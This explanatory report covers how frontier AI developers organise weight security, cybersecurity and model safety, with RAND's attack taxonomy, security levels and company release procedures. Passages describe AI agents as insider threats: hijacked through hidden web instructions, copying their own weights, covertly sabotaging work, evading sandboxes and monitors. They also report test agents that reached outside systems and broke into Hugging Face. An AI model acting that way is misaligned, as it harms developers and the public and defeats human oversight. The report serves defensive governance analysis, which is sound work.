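# How AI developers govern model-weight security and model safety together

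## What model safety, weight security and cybersecurity each protect

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large collection of numbers called model weights. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face the risk that someone will steal the weights. They also face the risk that a model will do harm while still in their hands, because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Developers generally assign these two risks, and the defence of their ordinary computer systems, to different teams with different managers.

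Model safety means preventing harm from what a model does or what people use it for. Safety teams test a model for dangerous abilities before release, train it to refuse certain requests, and run filters and monitors around it once it is in use. Weight security means preventing theft or unauthorised copying of the weights. Company cybersecurity covers all of a developer's systems, accounts, code and data, including the weights, and the chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for it. It can fail even when no one steals or copies the weights and the model behaves well. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

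Developers also treat safety and weight security separately in their own rules. Most frontier developers publish a frontier safety policy, which links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison has one heading for keeping unauthorised people away from the weights and another for the measures that govern a model in use.

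### Why weight theft is also a safety failure

Companies first had a commercial reason to guard weights, because someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the two costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

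Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Many of these are separate from the weights, including the filters that scan requests and answers, the usage logs, and the developer's ability to close an account. Safety fine-tuning, a late stage of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights. The developer also can't undo the loss. It can repair or withdraw a dangerously flawed model on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, accordingly lists unauthorised exfiltration of weights, meaning their removal from the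 developer's systems, as a "Critical Safety Incident".

An attacker can get much of the same benefit without accessing the weight file through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model. Because the attacker looks like a customer, the staff who monitor customer traffic for misuse may well notice before the staff who guard the servers.

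### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes towards the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee out of a password
- undermining the access-control system itself
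- bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

Heavy investment against one category of threat does not make up for a gap in another. A bribed engineer can still steal the weights of a company with excellent software defences.

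The framework sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) according to what they can spend, and matches each class to a security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
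| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

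To assign countermeasures to levels, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A countermeasure generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it blocks. The claimed protection is less certain at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

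The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for how a company is organised. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the security team has to treat colleagues as possible attackers, and the restrictions start to affect how researchers work. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

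RAND singled out some steps that developers could take early. One is to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, because most other controls depend on the company knowing where the copies are. Another is to reduce the number of people with access. Some experts wanted that number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In response to this disagreement, RAND suggests an interface that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. RAND also recommends an insider-threat programme, which looks for harm by people with legitimate access, and outside red teams, which the company pays to attack it as a real adversary would.

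### What has followed since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to specify the top level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the developers. The goal is that developers should be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

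The "weight enclave" at its centre is an isolated group of machines that holds the most sensitive weights, inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. Sensitive operations on the weights require two authorised people, and a physical limit on outgoing data should stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. The limit works because the file is so big. At an illustrative rate of one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to transfer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can, without government help, vet their staff well enough to resist a state.

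The ideas behind a model lack the protection that size gives the weights, because a few lines of code or an overheard conversation can carry them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and defines five "insight security levels", which add to the weight-security measures. Its central remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the knowledge their work requires. Someone who steals an insight rather than the weights still needs chips, data and engineers to produce a working model, but can apply the insight to every later model. Protecting insights also affects far more of a research company's daily work than locking a server does, because it restricts conversation,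 documents and travel.

Only rough estimates exist of the security levels developers have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no company had published such a figure. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with some controls that point towards SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run and a limit on outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces the limit in its network and SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The two estimates suggest progress of about one level in a year, but they share no method, neither is an audit, and both come from advocates of stronger security.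 If they are right, these defences cannot be relied on to stop a determined intelligence service.

### The AI agent as an insider

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run programs, read files and carry out tasks with many steps. Developers use agents in their own research, and some internal models have access to the systems on which the company trains and runs its models. An agent with this access is what security teams call an insider, because it has legitimate access and could use it to do harm.

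If an AI agent begins copying files it has no reason to touch, an outsider may have hijacked it through instructions hidden in a web page, which is a matter for company cybersecurity. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal that its training produced by accident, which is a model safety problem. If the files are model weights, possibly the agent's own, weight security is at stake in either case. The first log entries will probably look the same in both cases, so no team can tell from them alone which team should handle the incident. In 2026, agents being tested reached systems outside their test environments.

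Meserole divides the security of an agent into layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment it runs in, and the tools it can call. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but the environment and the tools allow firm limits, such as a blocked connection. Protection depends on both safety teams, who know most about the model, and security teams, who know most about the environment. One precaution he describes is to avoid giving a single agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside world all at once.

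Thiergart expects strong containment to gain time against a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, but she does not believe it could indefinitely hold a system far more capable than people. The SL5 draft classes misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat" and notes that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. Version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

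Internal models also make an ordinary theft more dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights "helpful-only" models, versions without the built-in safeguards, which developers keep for safety tests and research. A thief who takes one doesn't have to remove any safeguards. So the models the safety team uses for research can be among the most dangerous files the security team has to guard.

### One compromised account

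If an attacker takes over the account of a research engineer who is allowed to run experiments on an unreleased model's weights, the work might plausibly be divided among model safety, weight security and cybersecurity as follows.

The company's cybersecurity staff issue the hardware keys and check the laptops that should have kept the attacker out. Those responsible for weight security decide whether someone who gets into the account can copy the weights file or only send the model questions, and whether a transfer needs a second person's approval. Safety researchers are mainly a risk to guard against here, because some of their work, such as studying a model's internal mechanisms, needs direct access to the weights.

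Security teams also handle detection, through automatic alerts for unusual behaviour and through the insider-threat programme. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, that programme coordinates information security, personnel security, physical security, the legal department and human resources, but not model safety. The omission matters little if the intruder is human, but if an agent had been using the account, the people who could best interpret its behaviour would be outside the group handling the case.

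Shutting systems down is the decision most open to dispute. A security engineer on duty can suspend one account within minutes, but taking the servers that hold the weights offline may interrupt a training run or cut off paying customers, and the managers responsible for those will want a say. Unless the company has already authorized the CISO to do this, the decision goes to the chief executive while the attacker is still connected.

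After a suspected theft of model weights, security staff can establish whether a file was taken, but they need the safety team to judge the harm. The safety team has tested the model and can tell them what a thief could do with it, and whether the stolen version still had its safeguards. The legal department then works out whom the company must notify.

A real case at Anthropic resembled this one in part. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which for roughly two weeks ran in that setting without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of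 the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or entered the core networks. Weight security therefore held, but access control failed and a safety filter was absent where it might have mattered.

### Authority and independence

Whether any of these teams can act on what it finds depends on two properties. The first is authority, meaning the power to block or delay work, not just advise on it. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes something close to this, a security team that can refuse security compromises other parts of the company want. By that standard, a developer could buy all the equipment on the SL4 list and still fall short if a product manager can overrule the CISO.

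A team is independent when it doesn't answer to managers whose targets or pay depend on the release it is judging. A company can give a team independence without the power to stop a release, or the reverse. An outside red team may be fairly independent but unable to stop anything, while a CISO may hold a formal veto but report to the executive who has promised customers a launch date.

Protecting against insiders requires more independence than most organisation charts provide. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, the company recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. A security team that answers only to the chief executive cannot provide that protection through its reporting line. It would need controls that no single person can override, such as the two-person rule for weights,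 or direct access to the board.

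## Who runs safety and security at the main developers, and who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. A group of senior staff advises him, and the board can overrule him. The release rules OpenAI published in 2025 give the head of security no veto. OpenAI's handling of security has drawn particular scrutiny because its models account for the most known incidents of what the company calls "concerning" behaviour, according to a New York Times article carried by DT Next. The chain of command is different at Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, which has review councils.

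| Question | Answer at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who heads company security? | Dane Stuckey, chief information security officer since October 2024 |
| Who heads model safety? | Saachi Jain, within the organisation run by Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| Who is the first manager above both? | Unconfirmed; the chief executive, Sam Altman, if nobody lower down |
| Who may formally block a release? | Altman or his delegate, the board, and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

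### Stuckey, Brockman and company security

Stuckey has to divide attention between protecting model weights and dealing with unrelated security problems. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's private chat logs on a compromised device. According to DT Next, their report sat in OpenAI's official programme for such findings until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

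Unnamed OpenAI employees told the Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, make many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman is not closely involved. The Times had seen internal messages that supported some of the employees' other claims, but for this one it cited only their word. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI did not dispute this claim in its reply in the article. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman described how the company approached its own defense after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. His post fits the employees' account, though it doesn't show that Stuckey formally reports to him.

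Altman has the final say on a release, but if he does keep his distance from security, he depends on others to tell him how well the company protects the model. He could delegate the decision to Brockman, who is more involved in security, but Brockman would then be judging arrangements he helped make.

Brockman also has a say in OpenAI's commercial side. In August 2026 he told Denise Dresser, then chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. A security chief who reported to him would therefore report to someone with an interest in both sales and security.

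By November, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, was also running an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. One of them said Sottiaux reassigned some of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. He presumably has launches to deliver as well, so he may have to choose between a launch and a security fix. Reuters did not explain how his authority relates to Stuckey's.

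Sandboxes, the test environments where researchers stress-test new models, show why the division of responsibility matters. Researchers often modify them for their work. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of these and other internal tools, and that staff did not always test the modifications for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. Security staff rely on the same sandboxes to contain models, so someone needs the authority to stop researchers from changing them.

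### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title he expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. He had worked on aligning models with their developer's intentions and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

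Glaese's role combines safety with research, not with company security. She manages both the people who build models and the people who judge whether those models are safe. This may help safety staff influence a model early in its development. It also means she can settle a disagreement between the two groups before anyone outside research hears of it.

Jain's position has since become less clear. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without "interim", but did not indicate that the company had ended its search for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

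### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The spokesperson was responding to an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding it in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

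In both accounts, senior staff in OpenAI's existing teams now each take a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. The accounts differ over whether those people still form a Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the Financial Times account without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the denial and noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

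Constantin originally objected that no single team was still looking at all the risks together. OpenAI's statement weakens this objection, since Jain oversees all the subjects, but a manager with many other duties can't replace a team whose whole job is to compare risks. Some risks arise only when capabilities combine. OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the example of a model that is highly capable at hacking and can also act alone for long periods. Such a model might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist could miss this danger if someone else had the evidence about the model's autonomy.

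The subject leads also have a different job from Stuckey's. The cybersecurity lead studies what a model could do to computer systems, while Stuckey has to protect OpenAI's own systems. The two need to work together whenever a model good at hacking runs on OpenAI's servers. In an earlier, beta version of the framework, OpenAI instructed the Preparedness team to coordinate with Security and several other teams, and to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews releases.

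The 2025 version assigns no tasks to a Preparedness team by name. So even if the Financial Times is right, disbanding the team did not in itself break OpenAI's current framework, though it did depart from the company's recent plans. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and carry it out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

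### How a model gets approval

The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three subjects that Jain's leads cover. A release then goes through these steps:

1. **Scope.** Staff establish whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as major AI agents that only its own staff will use. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
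2. **Capabilities.** Staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts.
3. **Safeguards.** For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, matches each with safeguards and security controls, and estimates the risk that remains.
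4. **Recommendation.** The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. **Decision.** The chief executive or his delegate makes the final choice and may accept the remaining risk.
6. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

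The Safety Advisory Group has an important role in this procedure, but it has no authority over a release and no formal independence from the executives who want one. Company leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can act without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The framework also says that members should try to make their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

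An adverse recommendation may still matter because it leaves a record. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overrides the group therefore knows that staff and directors could find out. How much this restrains him depends on whether directors ask and whether employees feel safe asking.

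Leadership also controls the framework's rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which follows the same path to the chief executive. He can approve a change to a rule that would otherwise constrain him, unless the board intervenes.

### Whether the procedure covers weight security

OpenAI requires a set of security controls for any model at the High threshold, including strict access limits, continuous monitoring by on-call staff, and regular outside audits. The Safeguards Report must include the relevant security controls, so, formally, the Safety Advisory Group can object to poor protection of the weights as well as to dangerous behaviour by the model.

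The people responsible for those controls have a much smaller role in the decision. The leader of the safety organisation oversees the framework's rules with the Safety Advisory Group, but the framework mentions no equivalent role for the CISO. Under the framework, security assessment results go to company leadership, and management oversees the security programme. Stuckey may sit on the Safety Advisory Group, since its members come from across the company, but the framework doesn't list them.

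Suppose that a week before a launch, OpenAI's security staff discover that hundreds of employees can copy the weights of a model at the High threshold. They could report that the company had failed to meet its own security requirements, which apply during development as well as at release. The Safety Advisory Group could then find the safeguards inadequate and recommend a delay. If the chief executive judged the risk acceptable and went ahead, security staff could then only raise a concern about noncompliance under the framework or hope that the board stepped in.

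Stuckey may have emergency powers under internal rules, such as disconnecting a server, but the release procedure does not give him the power of refusal that RAND's SL4 benchmark includes.

OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document covers loss of control over a model, security risk management and incident response together. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's earlier document, remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

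In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise that older document before any model reached the Critical threshold. By August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was then preparing another version of the framework. A new version could change any of the powers described here.

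### The board and its committee

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed the committee itself to halt a release.

The committee's remit covers both model safety and security, so it is one of the few bodies that can consider a weakness in weight security alongside the danger of the model. The framework entitles it to information from company leadership but does not provide for the CISO to report to it directly. If leadership described a serious security problem as minor, the directors would need another source to find out.

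Some OpenAI employees shared concerns about weak security with directors as well as executives, including before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, five people told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the break-in to OpenAI's messaging system. Some of the staff who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Directors therefore received warnings from outside management, but the warnings did not oblige them to act.

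In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also wrote to the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a further body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he lost his job after a meeting with the head of safety, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. By the time they wrote, the three had lost the access to models and colleagues that had made them useful witnesses.

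### Outside advisers and assessors

In December 2025, OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners from outside the company. *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief (Coulton, 2025), described it as an advisory group. Such a council can bring security knowledge to the safety teams, but OpenAI does not have to follow its advice.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive access to some internal resources, including models still in training, source code and monitoring systems. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, according to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

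Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly act against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is more independent than the Safety Advisory Group because OpenAI's leadership does not appoint Apollo's staff. Apollo could influence a release through what it publishes and what it tells OpenAI, but Altman would still make the decision unless the board or its committee stepped in.

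## How a model's capabilities set the security it must have

Frontier safety policies link the protection of a model's weights to the results of its safety tests. When the safety team finds more dangerous abilities, the security team must keep out stronger attackers. A thief would gain little from a model that only summarises documents well, but many people might die if a model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon leaked. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, eleven cover weight security, nine set conditions for calling off a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

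### From a test result to a release

The safety team starts by measuring what the model can do. Its tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, a process known as elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models (Anthropic, 2026). Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the requirement for stricter security may never take effect.

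Someone then has to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The thresholds are mostly described in words, not set as test scores. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give "meaningful" help that would enable someone with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. Experts can disagree about whether the same results show meaningful help.

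Because of this uncertainty, developers sometimes act when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, before confirming that it has. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had already promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

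Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, the model needs both deployment safeguards and weight security. Deployment safeguards, such as filters on requests, matter most when customers get access, but the weights need protection as soon as they exist, which can be months earlier. OpenAI's framework allows for this difference at its High threshold, where a model needs security controls during development and the other safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold needs both during development.

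Senior people then decide whether the protections are good enough and whether the model can go ahead. The table shows who decides under OpenAI's 2025 framework and under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Decision | Likely source of the evidence | Who signs at OpenAI | Who signs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Safety staff who test the model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
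| Are the protections adequate? | Security staff for the weights, safety staff for the model's behaviour and filters | Chief executive or his delegate, after the group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| May the model go ahead? | Both sets of staff | Chief executive or his delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
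| May the rules change? | Staff and executives who propose the change | Chief executive, after the group's recommendation, unless the board intervenes | Board, in consultation with the Trust |

The division between safety and security staff in the second column is an inference. Anthropic's policy, for instance, assigns the risk assessment only to "internal subject matter experts". The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, must also approve if the case for going ahead is largely that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

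Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy does not require the CISO's signature.

### Claude Opus 4 and the insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security, and Anthropic first applied both in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these standards. Anthropic prepared them because it saw a growing risk that its next models would need them.

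The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to the policy text that METR reproduces. It covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and Anthropic's own employees. It also covered state programmes that use the same techniques against many targets, but not a state that develops a new method to break into one company. The attackers it covered broadly match RAND's OC3 class.

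To support its claim of protection, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, align its defences with established security frameworks, and plan audits that included tests by outside experts posing as attackers. It also had to show that models running on a partner's servers met the same criteria. In October 2024 Anthropic had described the controls it planned to use, while stressing that the list was not binding. Staff would lose permanent access to the weights. Anyone who needed temporary access would have to state a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also intended to plant fake weight files to catch intruders.

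On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote on insiders. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a highly skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard still covered threats from ordinary employees.

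When a company narrows a security standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because its security fell short. The narrower standard also left out some of the people best placed to steal the weights. Other developers made a different choice, at least in their written policies. Microsoft's, for example, promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for models it rates high-risk.

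Anthropic gave its reason in the change log at the end of the policy. The biological and chemical danger it was concerned about came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few could steal the weights. For the threshold on automating AI research, it mainly worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

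The second argument is stronger, because protecting the weights from employees does little to stop a model from misbehaving on the company's own servers. The first omits a possible connection between theft and mass misuse. An employee who stole the weights could post them online, and many people would then have a model without safeguards. Anthropic could repair its own service after a jailbreak, but it could not recall the stolen copies. Having few insiders capable of theft makes it less likely but does not reduce the harm it would cause.

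### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic also used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, they would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

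The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ greatly on weight security. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should stop many state-sponsored groups. Its own plan for such a model is protection "at least as strong" as ASL-3. Anthropic could therefore follow its plan and still leave the model open to attackers it recommends defending against.

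Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 at the threshold for automated AI research, along with controls on employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have AI systems search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These measures could improve security a great deal, but they do not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4.

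A separate threshold applies when a model has wide access to sensitive systems and enough skill at acting covertly that serious sabotage of the company from within is plausible. The recommended defences, which include internal compartments, code review and monitoring, are largely security measures, but the evidence about whether a model tends to deceive people has to come from safety researchers. Security staff and safety researchers would need to build a single case for keeping the model in use.

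Anthropic still promises to delay developing and releasing what it calls "highly capable" models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but this duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, and Anthropic must delay until its own match theirs.

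Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" only if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but didn't meet this definition would not trigger either promise to delay.

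Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, as version 3.1 of the policy made clearer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, considers honesty about such limits better than promises a company will not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new text describes more accurately how Anthropic is likely to behave under competition, but security staff lose a useful argument because they can no longer tell executives that inadequate protection of the weights obliges the company to stop.

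### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's standards

OpenAI defines its security standard for High models by what the company must do, without setting out a list of attackers like the one in ASL-3. It requires six kinds of practice:

- threat modelling and risk management
- several layers of defence
- control of access
- secure development and suppliers
- security in daily operations
- auditing and transparency

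Auditors can check whether these practices exist, but that does not establish whether they would stop a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR examined, uses security levels modelled on RAND's. It recommends level 2 for models that reach its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, or for harmful manipulation of people. It recommends level 3 when a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 when a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. DeepMind says the whole field must adopt level 4.

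DeepMind gives models that can automate AI research more protection than models that can assist with weapons, because a thief could use the first kind to build other dangerous models. But level 2 is weak protection against weapons misuse, since RAND designed SL2 to stop a capable individual hacker, not a criminal group or an insider. Anthropic uses ASL-3, which covers criminal groups, for a broadly similar weapons threshold. The two companies' controls may be more similar in practice, because DeepMind expects the measures behind each level to change considerably.

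| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-security standard | ASL-3 or better; roughly SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | Six kinds of practice for High models; further safeguards for Critical ones | Levels 2 to 4, in line with RAND's |
| Attackers covered | Under ASL-3: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, states using untargeted methods | No list comparable to Anthropic's | Those RAND assigns to each level |
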